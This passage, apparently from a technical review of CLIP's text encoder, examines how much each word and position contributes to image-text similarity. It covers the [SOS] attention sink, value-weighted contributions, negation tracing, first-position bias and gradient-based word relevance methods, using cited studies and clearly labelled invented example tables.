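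*SafeGuider* (2025) describes a different pattern in the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. In the first six layers, [EOS] spreads its attention fairly evenly, and in the last six it focuses more on content words such as "man", "umbrella" and "walking". This shift is compatible with a strong sink, because even if [SOS] receives 0.68 of the attention, the words can still divide the remaining third very unevenly. The even spread in the early layers is harder to reconcile with *CLIP Tricks You*, whose heatmap for one prompt shows a strong preference for [SOS] in every layer after the first. Leaving [SOS] out of the measurement could produce this disagreement.

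### Why attention weights are not contributions

A contribution also depends on the value vector, so ranking tokens by contribution can give quite a different order from ranking them by attention weight. The following invented numbers describe one head with two-dimensional vectors. The last column gives the part of each contribution along an image vector (0.6, 0.8), which is the part that raises the score.

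| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length | Part along image vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SOS] | 0.68 | (0.5, 0) | (0.34, 0) | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| "a" | 0.04 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.02, 0.02) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| "black" | 0.10 | (1, 4) | (0.10, 0.40) | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| "dog" | 0.15 | (4, −2) | (0.60, −0.30) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| [EOS] | 0.03 | (1, 1) | (0.03, 0.03) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

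[SOS] gets more than four times as much attention as "dog", but "dog" adds about twice as much to [EOS] because its value vector is nine times as long. "Dog" makes the longest contribution, but much of it points away from this image vector, and "black" adds three times as much as "dog" to the match. A different image would change only the last column.

*CLIP Tricks You* takes this into account for images, ranking patches by the length of their weighted value vectors, but its argument about text uses only the weights.

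Value vectors without attention weights are not enough either, as *TraceCLIP* found for image patches. On COCO photos, it compared three kinds of patch vector with the text vector of an object's category and measured how often the best-matching patch lay inside the object's box. With ViT-B/16, the rate was 19.9% for the final patch states, 21.8% for the last layer's value vectors, and 65.7% for the contributions to [CLS], which multiply the values by the attention weights in each head. With ViT-L/14, the rates were 14.0%, 26.4% and 68.9%.

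*TraceCLIP* also found where the information becomes hard to recover. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the output of the attention step identified an object's category in 35.7% of boxes. Adding that output to the existing patch state reduced this to 15.1%. A patch's final state is thus a worse guide to what the patch gave [CLS] than the contribution itself. If the same is true of text, a method such as TCLIP would work better if it compared patches with each word's $C_n$ rather than the word's last-layer state.

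### Does the start token crowd out the words?

*CLIP Tricks You* concludes that the sink keeps [EOS] from capturing the text's meaning, and that this contributes to the low similarity between the text and the patches that show the object. The attention weights do not support such a strong conclusion.

Because the [SOS] state is the same for every prompt, each head always adds the same vector from it, multiplied by the attention weight. In the table, this vector is (0.5, 0). If changing "dog" to "cat" leaves the weight at 0.68, [SOS] contributes (0.34, 0) in both cases, which cancels out when one compares the two states. If the weight falls to 0.60, the contribution shrinks to (0.30, 0) but keeps its direction. A head can therefore pass on only one number through [SOS], the amount of attention that did not go to the words. It may put its weight on [SOS] when the prompt contains nothing that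 it responds to.

A large constant part can still make different texts look more alike. Sharing a long component reduces the angle between two text vectors and the difference between their cosines with an image. But CLIP learned its weights with the sink in place, so training can compensate by lengthening the words' value vectors, shrinking the constant direction in the final projection, or raising the scale $\alpha$ in the loss to amplify small differences in cosine.

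Kim and colleagues state the crowding argument mathematically. Let $\varepsilon$ be the attention on all tokens except [SOS], divided by the attention on [SOS]. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is far below 1 and that the squared lengths of the words' value vectors are at most about $1/\varepsilon$ times the squared length of [SOS]'s value vector. Then a head's outputs at any two positions point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of $1-O(\varepsilon)$.

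The assumptions fit [EOS] rather badly. With 0.68 of its attention on [SOS], $\varepsilon$ is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, not far below 1. The 20-to-1 ratio gives a similar value, 0.4, for a prompt with eight other tokens. The proposition applies better to tokens near the start, which have few others to attend to, and perhaps to individual heads with a stronger sink than the average. At $\varepsilon=0.47$, the other tokens would together contribute as much as [SOS] if their value vectors all pointed the same way and were a little more than twice as long as that of [SOS].

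Image generators allow a rough check on what the [EOS] state contains. In *Follow the Flow* (2025), Kaplan, Toker and colleagues encoded a prompt, kept the output states of chosen tokens and replaced all the others with states from an empty prompt. They generated an image from these states and had a vision-language model judge what it showed. With SDXL-Turbo, a generator that uses CLIP, images made from [EOS] alone matched the prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the full set of states, so the [EOS] state must contain much of the prompt's meaning.

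*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) reports a related test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and No used 458 prompts for which the generator reproduces a picture from its training data. They scored each new image's similarity to the original output, treating scores above 0.5 as near copies. Similarity was still 0.42 when they set the states of all the words to zero, but only 0.04 when they kept the words and set [EOS] and the padding to zero. Yet changing certain words before encoding can alter the image. Kim and No conclude that the [EOS] state has largely absorbed the words' influence by the time the encoder finishes.

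These prompts are unusual, and the padding complicates the test. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused positions with more end tokens, whose states are nearly identical to that of [EOS], so zeroing the words left dozens of near copies in place. *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem for the prompt "a man riding a bicycle" and got a similar image from a single end token, but this is only one example.

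The sink could affect heatmaps even if [EOS] captures the text well. Suppose every text vector contains the same component $g$, from [SOS] or from the bias terms. The similarity of a patch $p$ to any text then includes $p\cdot g$, which adds the same pattern to the heatmap for every prompt. If $p\cdot g$ is lower on objects than around them, it would contribute to the inversion of the maps. Gandelsman and colleagues remove a pattern of this kind from their heatmaps by subtracting the average map over all ImageNet categories. Applying the same subtraction to the inverted maps would test whether a constant component is responsible.

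### How words mix on the way to [EOS]

Direct contributions belong to positions, so to credit them to words, one has to know how much each state has absorbed from its neighbours.

Attention patterns suggest that some absorption occurs. In "a black car and a white clock", Kim and colleagues found that "clock" attends more to "white" than to unrelated words, after excluding the special tokens and rescaling the remaining attention. Over many prompts, attention was higher between an adjective and its own noun than between unrelated words. However, the output states of "black" and "car" were no more similar to each other than those of words that don't belong together. Kim and colleagues suspect that the sink keeps this information from reaching the output states. But similarity is a weak test of this, because the state at "car" could record that the car is black without resembling the state at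 "black".

Kaplan and colleagues directly tested what individual states contain by generating images from one token at a time, using 3,891 words and expressions from about 1,050 prompts. Their main results are for FLUX, an image generator whose main text encoder is T5, a language model that lets every token draw on both earlier and later ones. For 89% of the expressions, at least one token could produce the right object on its own, and usually only one or two could. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", "Gate" was enough. The tokenizer splits "pelican" into three pieces, and only the middle one, "lic", produced a pelican.

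The remaining tokens seem to be redundant for the generator. When Kaplan and colleagues removed them from 339 prompts, the share of images that matched the prompt rose from 83.5% to 87.0%.

They found less mixing between separate expressions. In about 11% of 15,950 pairs of expressions from the same prompt, the image generated from one expression showed information from the other. For the prompt "a green dog", the image generated from "dog" showed no trace of "green". The 11% figure is rough because the model's judgments of these images matched those of human raters in only 81% of the cases checked.

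About half of the transfers in FLUX went from a later expression to an earlier one. In "a pool by a table", for example, the state for "pool" came to represent a pool table. This can't happen in CLIP, because its causal mask prevents tokens from receiving information from later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on single expressions with SDXL-Turbo, and the results for CLIP look quite different:

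| | FLUX (T5) | SDXL-Turbo (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that a token can draw on | all | itself and earlier ones |
| Expressions for which no single token is enough | 11% | 55% |
| Where the sufficient token usually is | varies | last token of the expression |

In "Times Square", the token that produced the place was "square", which can use information from "times". A large direct contribution from "square" would therefore reflect the whole name, while the direct contribution from "times" might be small even though the meaning depends on it.

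The causal mask explains why the sufficient token comes last, but not why CLIP's word states are so weak. Kaplan and colleagues also tested SANA, a generator that uses the language model Gemma. Gemma also has a causal mask, yet it had a sufficient token for over 89% of the expressions. This is probably because Gemma is trained to predict the next word at every position, so each state is trained directly, whereas CLIP's loss depends only on [EOS]. The method also puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because isolating a word means replacing [EOS], where CLIP stores most of the information.

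A feature missing from an image may still be present in the word's state. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's state with an average of that word's states at the same position in unrelated sentences. This removes everything the state contained about the rest of the prompt. Three recent generators, which use either T5 alongside CLIP or the language model Qwen3, still produced images about as good as before, including for prompts with several objects and colours. If these generators work without context in the word states, they may also make no use of it when it is there. The state at "dog" could then contain "green" without any effect on the picture.

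Kaplan and colleagues found cases of this kind with FLUX. About 7% of the expressions were missing from the images generated from each of their tokens and from the full prompt. When they had a language model describe these tokens' states, the description was coherent in about two thirds of the cases. For "tuba", the model described a musical instrument, while the image from the token "tub" showed a lamp. In all 100 instances of "without" they looked at, the generator drew the object that the prompt excluded.

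### Where CLIP processes "no"

Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, avoided the generator altogether and measured the effect on CLIP's own score. They used pairs of sentences such as "There are some giraffes." and "There are no giraffes.", each with a photo that fits one of them. They ran the sentence with "no" through the text encoder and stored every hidden state. Then they ran the other sentence and replaced a single state, at layer $l$ and position $p$, with the stored one. The effect of that state is the share of the score difference that the replacement reproduces:

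$$E(l,p)=\frac{s(I,T)-s^{*}_{l,p}(I,T)}{s(I,T)-s(I,T_{\text{no}})}$$

Here $T$ is the sentence without "no", $T_{\text{no}}$ is the sentence with it, and $s^{*}_{l,p}$ is the score after the replacement. If $T$ scores 28, $T_{\text{no}}$ scores 24, and the replacement lowers the score of $T$ to 25, the effect is 75%.

Replacing the state at "no" before the first layer must reproduce the whole difference, because the sentences differ only at that word. Replacing the [EOS] state after the last layer must do the same. The experiment shows how the difference moves from "no" to [EOS] in the layers between.

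Up to layer 3, nearly all the effect stayed at "no". At layer 4, the effect at "no" dropped sharply, and an effect appeared at the last two positions, the full stop and [EOS]. These two contributed about equally until layer 7, and no single position in the middle layers reproduced more than 60% of the difference. From layer 8 on, the effect was concentrated at [EOS]. When the photo matched the sentence with "no", the first token of the object's name also had a visible effect, most clearly in the middle layers.

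The attention weights are consistent with this route. Only 8% of the heads gave clearly more attention to "no" than to "some" or "a" in the same place. The most selective head was in layer 4, and its extra attention came mainly from the full stop. In a second set of 554 sentences with "no", the selective heads were similarly concentrated in layers 1 to 4, and the same head stood out again.

Some of the information about "no" therefore seems to reach [EOS] through the full stop. The direct-contribution formula would count that part as the full stop's contribution, although the full stop has no meaning of its own here. [EOS] also already holds the information about "no" by layer 8, whereas in the image encoder the last four attention layers account for most of the direct effect. Any effect of later layers on this information would appear in the feed-forward terms or in [EOS]'s contribution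 to itself, neither of which is assigned to a word.

Quantmeyer and colleagues traced this route only for the about 150 sentences that CLIP got clearly right. Overall, CLIP chose the correct sentence in 68.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The selective heads behaved the same way when CLIP was wrong, so their attention to "no" does not explain when CLIP succeeds. *NAST* (2026) has since adapted the tracing method to chest X-ray captions to find the parts of CLIP's text encoder that respond to negation.

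All the sentences in the tracing experiment also ended in a full stop, which many CLIP prompts lack. Without one, as in "a photo with no dog", the last word or [EOS] itself would have to pick up the information from "no", and that information could take a different route.

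## How a word's position changes its influence

The same words can affect CLIP's text vector more or less depending on their position in the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from long captions, in which researchers can move whole sentences around, and it shows that CLIP makes better use of text near the start. Experiments with short lists of objects show the same pattern, with some exceptions.

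### Moving sentences in long captions

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* measures this through retrieval. The model has to pick the photo in a collection that matches a caption, or the caption that matches a photo. Accuracy is how often its first choice is right. The main test set, DOCCI, has 5,000 photos with captions of about 140 tokens. That is too long for the original CLIP, so its tests used only the first two sentences of each caption, an average of 46.6 tokens.

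One test placed up to five copies of "This is a photo." before these sentences. The copies push the informative words to later positions without helping to identify the photo. Accuracy fell for all four models: OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2. The drop was much larger for the two SigLIP models, even with one or two copies.

Truncation may also cause some of the loss with five copies. SigLIP cuts off everything after 64 tokens, and if each copy takes up five tokens, five copies lengthen the average text from 43.8 to about 69. The average text still fits with one or two copies, so truncation is unlikely to explain the early drop. The copies also give the output token more text to attend to, which could weaken the influence of the other words regardless of their position.

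Swapping the first two sentences avoids both problems because the length stays the same. The swap lowered SigLIP2's score by 8.5 percentage points when picking captions for DOCCI photos. For the SigLIP models, it cancelled out the benefit of having a second sentence.

OpenAI's CLIP was an exception on Urban1k, a set of 1,000 street scenes. The swap raised its accuracy by 0.1 points when it picked photos and lowered it by 1.3 points when it picked captions. The paper suggests that CLIP's lower overall accuracy could explain this. The content of the sentences may also matter. Leaving out the second sentence lowered CLIP's accuracy by 21.5 points on Urban1k, compared with 9.5 on DOCCI, probably because many street scenes have similar opening sentences. The gain from moving the more distinctive second sentence to the front could therefore roughly offset the loss from moving the first one back.

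Long-CLIP accepts the full captions but has the same weakness. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered its accuracy on DOCCI by 9.7 points, and removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1. The average cosine similarity between photos and their full captions was 0.308, compared with 0.320 for the first sentence alone, so the additional details moved the text vector slightly away from the image vector even though they were correct.

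The paper also plots how strongly [EOS] attends to each position in the last layer, averaged over the DOCCI captions. It uses the attention scores before the softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to 1. The plot leaves out [SOS], which gets 35–40% of the attention. For Long-CLIP, the scores peak at the early tokens and decline steadily after about the tenth. The weights after the softmax also decline. Like the other attention measurements, this one leaves out the value vectors.

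### Separating position from content

The first sentence of a long caption usually summarizes the picture. Moving it later could lower performance because the start of the text counts more, but a model that relies on the most informative sentence might also do worse when the order is unusual. Removing the sentence is even weaker evidence about position, because its information is lost too.

Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, separated the two factors. They divided each Urban1k caption into six segments, kept one and replaced the other five with padding tokens. They then placed the remaining segment at each of the six positions in turn. If $A(s,p)$ is the retrieval accuracy with segment $s$ at position $p$, two comparisons are possible:

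$$\text{position: } A(s,p)-A(s,0)\qquad\qquad \text{content: } A(s,p)-A(s',p)$$

The first compares the same words in different places, and the second compares different words in the same place.

Both a segment's position and its content mattered for Long-CLIP. Every segment worked best at the start, including those from the end of the caption. With the first segment at the start, Long-CLIP found the right photo in 58.1% of cases, compared with 27.8% when that segment was at the end. The first segment also did better than the others at any given position, so it contains more useful information. Replacing the padding with meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text produced a similar pattern.

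The attention scores support this division. When *CLIP Is Shortsighted* repeated its measurement with the first and fourth sentences swapped, the early positions still had the highest scores. But the scores between positions 50 and 100, where the summary now was, rose by about 0.2. All else being equal, that increase multiplies a token's attention weight by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2.

The size of the position effect is less certain, as results for TULIP show. This long-caption model encodes the distances between tokens instead of giving each position its own vector. In Wu and Albreiki's test, moving the first segment to the third position lowered TULIP's accuracy from 66% to 6.5%, but Long-CLIP's only from 58.2% to 48.5%. With complete captions, however, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered TULIP's score by 7.3 points and that of a Long-CLIP model of the same size by 8.7.

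TULIP may therefore be reacting to the padding rather than to the position alone. Long stretches of padding before the text are probably unlike anything in its training data. The causal mask makes this worse for late segments, because their words can attend to the padding before them, while words at the start cannot. The test is good evidence that early positions have an advantage, but it may exaggerate the size of that advantage in ordinary captions.

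Wu and Albreiki also tested the original CLIP on short COCO captions. They split the first 12 tokens into three segments and moved these across the whole 77-token window. CLIP was again biased toward early positions, though less strongly. Most of the positions in this test are far past the end of a typical caption, so it is of little use for judging whether the third word of a short prompt counts more than the eighth.

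### The order of objects in short prompts

Lists of objects provide better evidence about short prompts. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "pizza and apple and desk", built from 72 kinds of object. They compared each list's vector with the vectors of single-object prompts and recorded which listed object was closest. If order made no difference, the object in each position of a four-object list would be closest about 25% of the time.

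| Text encoder | First object closest (%) | Fourth object closest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 50.3 | 6.8 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 64.0 | 3.8 |
| CLIP trained on DataComp | 71.1 | 3.9 |
| CLIP with a RoBERTa text encoder | 44.0 | 14.2 |
| SigLIP | 58.1 | 9.7 |
| Sentence-BERT (text only) | 29.0 | 33.6 |
| SimCSE (text only) | 27.6 | 34.8 |

All the models trained on images and text favoured the first object, while the two trained only on text slightly favoured the last. The percentages show how often an object came closest, not its share of the vector, so an object that was always closest by a tiny margin would score 100%. The comparison may also be biased towards the first object, because the object in a single-object prompt is near the start too.

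A second experiment avoids this problem by using images. The models had to choose between a correct caption and one that named an absent object. When the correct caption began with the largest object in the picture and the wrong caption began with the absent object, OpenAI's CLIP was right 99.6% of the time. When these objects came last, its accuracy fell to 52.2%, close to chance.

The two versions differed in more than word order. In the paper's example, the picture shows a large toaster, a car and a hat. The first wrong caption replaces the toaster with a truck. The second keeps the toaster but moves it to the front of the caption, and replaces the hat. The second mistake is harder for CLIP to detect because the hat is smaller and CLIP's image encoder favours large objects.

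A test in the supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* helps to separate these causes. Encoding each object in its own prompt and combining the vectors removes any effect of order, and it raised accuracy on the harder version from 52.2% to 88.6%. Most of the loss therefore seems to arise when CLIP encodes several objects in one prompt, and object size may explain much of the rest.

The supplement also contains exceptions to the first-object preference. In one test, longer prompts surrounded the objects with phrases such as "with its radiant glow". For pairs of simple shapes, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was closer to the second object in 60.5% of cases. Abbasi and colleagues describe the results for long prompts as similar to those for short ones, but this isn't true of OpenAI's models on the simple shapes.

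The vector can contain information about a word even when that word has little effect on similarity. Abbasi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read from the vector which object stood at each position. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and lists of four objects, the classifiers identified the first object in 87.2% of cases, the two middle ones in about 31% and the last in 74.5%, although the last was rarely the closest match. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that, for descriptions of scenes with simple shapes, linear classifiers recovered the attributes of individual objects from the text embedding with over 80% accuracy, however many objects there were.

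### Why the start counts more

The most likely cause is that most of CLIP's training captions were short, so the vectors for later positions received little training. *Long-CLIP* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) tested CLIP on captions of increasing length and found that accuracy grew very slowly after about 20 tokens. The Long-CLIP model kept improving as the same captions grew longer, so the later text did contain useful information.

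Training on long captions didn't remove the preference for the start, however. Zhang and colleagues trained Long-CLIP on about a million long captions, and also paired each image with a short summary so that the model would stay good at short texts. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* points out that this summary is the opening sentence of the long caption. Both texts therefore start with the most useful sentence, which may often be enough to pick out the image from the others in the training batch.

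The paper's own model, DeBias-CLIP, keeps the long caption but changes the short one. It drops the opening sentence, randomly selects some of the others and shuffles them. It then inserts padding between [SOS] and the text, so the words occupy later positions. For a four-sentence caption, the short text might be padding followed by the fourth and second sentences.

The table shows how often models based on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 found the right photo for a caption. Each of the last three rows adds one change to the row above.

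| Training | COCO, short captions (%) | Urban1k, long captions (%) | DOCCI, long captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP, one pass through the data | 40.4 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| Long-CLIP, three passes | 40.6 | 82.7 | 75.2 |
| Without the opening sentence | 42.2 | 92.6 | 80.9 |
| With random selection of sentences | 41.9 | 92.5 | 80.8 |
| With padding (DeBias-CLIP) | 43.0 | 93.0 | 79.7 |

Leaving out the opening sentence accounts for nearly all of the improvement on long captions that longer training doesn't explain. DeBias-CLIP also depends less on sentence order. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered its score on DOCCI by 3.5 points, compared with 9.7 for Long-CLIP. Its attention scores are almost level along the caption, though somewhat higher at the very start.

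The same training helped SigLIP and SigLIP2 less, and they still lost 6.1 and 6.5 points after the swap. All these models start from existing weights, so part of the preference probably remains from the original training. Wu and Albreiki's results fit this explanation. They trained a version of Long-CLIP on captions with shuffled sentences and repeated their test with isolated segments. The loss from moving the first segment to the end fell by only about a third, from 30.3 points to 19.9.

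Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the preference in short lists comes from the images. CLIP's image encoder gives more weight to large objects, which cover more patches. In a sample of 200,000 image-text pairs from LAION, captions usually mentioned the largest object early. By matching texts to images, the text encoder could therefore learn to give the most weight to the first object. Consistent with this, the preference grew as a model went from 2 to 10 billion training examples. Abbasi and colleagues did not train a model on captions with a different order, which would be a more direct test.

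CLIP's architecture therefore doesn't fix how much each position counts. Long-CLIP and DeBias-CLIP have the same layers, causal mask and number of parameters, but different training texts gave them different attention curves and different sensitivity to order. The preference for the start also appears in models with different designs, including SigLIP and the RoBERTa version of CLIP, which have no causal mask, and TULIP, which encodes positions differently.

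Attention heads within a single text encoder can favour different word positions. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) examines a very small CLIP-like model whose one-layer text encoder was trained on sentences such as "17 is on the left of 19", where the numbers stand for objects. In one attention head, the end token gave most weight to the first object, whichever number it was. Three other heads tended to favour the later object. A model with a causal mask can therefore learn either preference, so a weighting of tokens by position that suits one CLIP model may be wrong for another.

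### What image generators add

Image generators also tend to favour the first object mentioned, but this is weaker evidence about CLIP's score because the generators use the states of all tokens.

Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, gave Stable Diffusion 400 prompts that each named two animals. Only the first animal appeared in 46% of the images, and only the second in 20%. When they hid the states of all the words, leaving only the special tokens and padding, only the first animal appeared in 33.25% of the images and only the second in 42%. So the preference for the first animal seems to come mainly from the word states, which CLIP's score does not use.

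Chen and colleagues blame the causal mask, which in "a cat and a dog" lets the state at "dog" include information about the cat. When they replaced the second animal's state with one from a prompt about that animal alone, the share of images showing only the second animal rose from 20% to 30.25%. This supports their account for image generators, and it does not conflict with the evidence from models without a mask, because that evidence concerns the vector for the whole text.

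Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, looked for a property of the word states that could predict which objects and attributes go missing. They used entropy, which measures how evenly the magnitude of a state is spread over its $d$ numbers:

$$p_{i,j}=\frac{|c_{i,j}|}{\sum_{k}|c_{i,k}|},\qquad H_i=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{j}p_{i,j}\log p_{i,j}$$

Here $c_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the output state of token $i$. The entropy is 0 if only one of these numbers is nonzero and 1 if they all have the same magnitude.

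Words named later had higher entropy, and words with higher entropy were more often missing or wrong in the image. To rule out word choice as the cause, Hong and colleagues compared the same nouns in early and late positions. Entropy was only 0.0033 higher on average in the late position, but the increase was consistent across nouns, at slightly more than one standard deviation of the differences.

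High entropy largely means that a state points in a direction that CLIP's token states share. Turning the states towards this direction raised the proportion of missing concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, while turning them away lowered it to 22.3%. The TIE method therefore strengthens words with high entropy and adjusts how close attributes are to objects. On the SDXL generator, it raised a score for correct colours from 0.594 to 0.700. These results concern the token states that image generators use, so higher entropy at a late word doesn't show that the word contributes less to CLIP's final embedding.

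Hong and colleagues also found that attention in the text encoder's first layer distinguished an attribute's own object from other objects almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.980 for one of the encoders. The AUC is the probability that a matching pair gets a higher score than a non-matching one, and 0.5 is chance. But attributes usually stand next to their objects, and when the researchers corrected for the distance between the words, the AUC fell to 0.648. Most of the apparent link between "black" and "car" in this layer may therefore reflect how close the words are, and the same could be true of the adjective-noun attention that Kim and colleagues found.

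## How much each word counts toward a score

Explaining a single CLIP score requires a number for how much each word in the prompt contributes to its match with the image. Two common ways to get this number are to remove the word and score the prompt again, or to use gradients to estimate how strongly the score depends on the word.

### Removing a word

The table applies the deletion measure $\Delta_i$ to the prompt "a black dog" and two photos. $\Delta_i$ is the score of the full prompt minus the score without word $i$. The numbers are invented.

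| Prompt | Score, photo of a black dog | Effect of the missing word | Score, photo of a brown dog | Effect of the missing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a black dog" | 0.290 | – | 0.262 | – |
| "black dog" | 0.288 | 0.002 | 0.261 | 0.001 |
| "a dog" | 0.272 | 0.018 | 0.275 | −0.013 |
| "a black" | 0.225 | 0.065 | 0.205 | 0.057 |

"Dog" has the largest effect for both photos. "Black" raises the score for the black dog and lowers it for the brown one, so no fixed weight for "black" would be right for both. With CLIP's scale $\alpha$ at its cap of 100, even this small negative effect makes "a dog" 3.7 times as likely as "a black dog" for the photo of the brown dog.

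The effects do not add up to the score. For the black dog, they total 0.085, while the score is 0.290. Dividing each effect by the total gives percentages that can be hard to interpret as shares of the score. "Dog" gets 76% for the black dog, but for the brown dog it gets 127% and "black" gets −29%.

Deletion can also create prompts that nobody would write, such as "a black", so part of the drop in score could come from the odd wording. Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021) checked this in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* after removing noun phrases from captions, which left fragments such as "getting ready to swing at a baseball game". An automatic grammar score had a correlation of only 0.1 with CLIP's output, so broken grammar alone seems to matter little. Removing many words is riskier because the captions become ambiguous and unlike the model's usual input, as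 Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. Their method can give more weight to versions with few missing tokens.

A word can change the text representation a lot without contributing much to what the prompt describes, so measuring how far the representation moves, instead of how much the score changes, can mislead. Hong and colleagues masked words in the first attention layer of the CLIP encoders that image generators use. Masking function words, such as articles and prepositions, moved the encoders' output 8.4 times as far as masking an attribute. Yet it made the generator lose the intended concept only 1.5 percentage points more often.

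### Estimating relevance from gradients

Deletion needs a separate run of the text encoder for every word, while gradient methods need only one forward and one backward pass. *No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) used a gradient method to make an early case that CLIP's score often depends on only some of the meaningful words in a prompt. The paper argued that this makes CLIP sensitive to phrasing.

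They adopted the method from earlier work by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. It starts from the attention weights in each head and multiplies every weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. To see what this product measures, take one head and let $a_n$ be the weight that [EOS] gives to position $n$. The head's output is $o=\sum_n a_n v_n$, so

$$a_n\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_n}=a_n\,(g\cdot v_n),\qquad g=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o}$$

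The product includes the value vector $v_n$ and $g$, the direction in which changing the head's output would raise the score. It estimates how much position $n$'s direct contribution adds to the score for this image, which raw attention weights cannot show.

The method then combines the layers. Let $A^{(l,h)}$ be the matrix of attention weights for head $h$ in layer $l$, and $H$ the number of heads:

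$$\bar A^{(l)}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A^{(l,h)}\odot A^{(l,h)}\right)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A^{(l)}R$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, and the plus sign means replacing negative products with zero. $R$ has a row and a column for every position. It starts as the identity matrix, in which each position depends only on itself, and every layer updates it once. After the last layer, the [EOS] row gives the relevance of each token. When a word has several tokens, Paiss and colleagues use the highest of their relevance values.

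Multiplying by $R$ lets the method follow indirect routes. With two layers, the result is

$$R=I+\bar A^{(1)}+\bar A^{(2)}+\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the entry for "black" in the [EOS] row is 0.02 in the first layer and 0.03 in the second. The first layer also has an entry of 0.30 from "black" to "dog", and the second has an entry of 0.20 from "dog" to [EOS], so the route through "dog" adds 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. If the other products are negligible, the relevance of "black" is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11, and more than half of it comes from the indirect route.

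This is an advantage over direct contributions, which would credit that part to "dog". But the rule accounts only for the routes and leaves out how the feed-forward steps transform the information. Its values also may not match the effect of deleting a word.

### Strawberries without muffins

Paiss and colleagues found clear examples of words counting unequally in image generation. They studied FuseDream, which searches an image generator's possible outputs for a picture with a high CLIP score. It generates random images and starts from the highest-scoring ones. For "a photo of a strawberry muffin", all the starting images showed strawberries, and the final picture was shaped like a strawberry. For "a photo of a flaming dog", most of the starting images showed flames. In both prompts the dominant word came before the other, so its position may have contributed.

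For the strawberry images, most of the relevance was on "strawberry" and little was on "muffin". That alone doesn't prove that CLIP neglects "muffin", because a word shouldn't raise the score of a picture that doesn't show the object it names. The more serious problem is that these pictures scored so well without a muffin. The relevance values can't show whether "muffin" lowered the score or had no effect, because the method sets negative products to zero.

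To correct the imbalance, Paiss and colleagues added a term to the quantity that the search minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w\in S}R_w$$

Here $R_w$ is the relevance of word $w$, $S$ is the set of words that should matter and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. For FuseDream, $S$ contained the nouns whose relevance was below 0.7 for an image generated without the correction. The term favours images for which CLIP's score depends more on the neglected words, and it leaves CLIP's weights unchanged.

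In a study with 46 participants, most preferred the corrected image for 33 of 53 prompts. For the seven prompts with compound nouns, 86.6% of the votes went to the corrected images. The term also helped when editing photos of faces with StyleCLIP, another method that optimises a CLIP score. For "a person with purple hair", StyleCLIP sometimes coloured the shirt and the background. The average rating for how well the result fitted the prompt rose from 1.17 to 2.29 out of 5, but the edited faces looked less like the original people. These ratings cover only the images that the correction changed.

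A related loss improved image classification. The researchers added it to CoOp, a method that replaces the words around a category name with learned vectors. With only one training image per category, these vectors can pick up irrelevant details, which may leave the name with little relevance. The loss raises the relevance of the name for the correct category and lowers it for the wrong ones. With ViT-B/16 and 16 learned vectors, ImageNet accuracy rose from 63.66% to 67.09%. CLIP with handwritten prompts had already reached 66.73%, so most of the gain recovered accuracy lost by using learned vectors.

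These results suggest that the relevance values are informative, because images and prompts improved when the values rose. They do not show whether a word with twice the relevance has twice the effect on the score.

### How Grad-ECLIP scores words

*Grad-ECLIP*, whose image heatmaps did well in the pointing game, also assigns a score to each word. It starts from nearly the same product of attention, value vector and gradient:

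$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big),\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c},\qquad \lambda_i=\Phi(q_{\text{EOS}}\cdot k_i)$$

The index $c$ runs over the numbers in the value vector $v_i$, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The difference is in $\lambda_i$. *Grad-ECLIP* found the attention weights too concentrated on a few tokens to be useful, so it takes the match between query and key before the softmax and rescales it so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1.

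This change makes the weights much more even. Suppose the matches for four tokens are 6, 3, 2 and 0. The rescaled weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0, so the first token gets twice the weight of the second, whereas the softmax would give it about 20 times the weight. The token with the lowest match always gets a score of zero, however long its value vector is. The word scores are therefore a modified version of the direct contributions and do not reproduce what CLIP's attention adds to [EOS].

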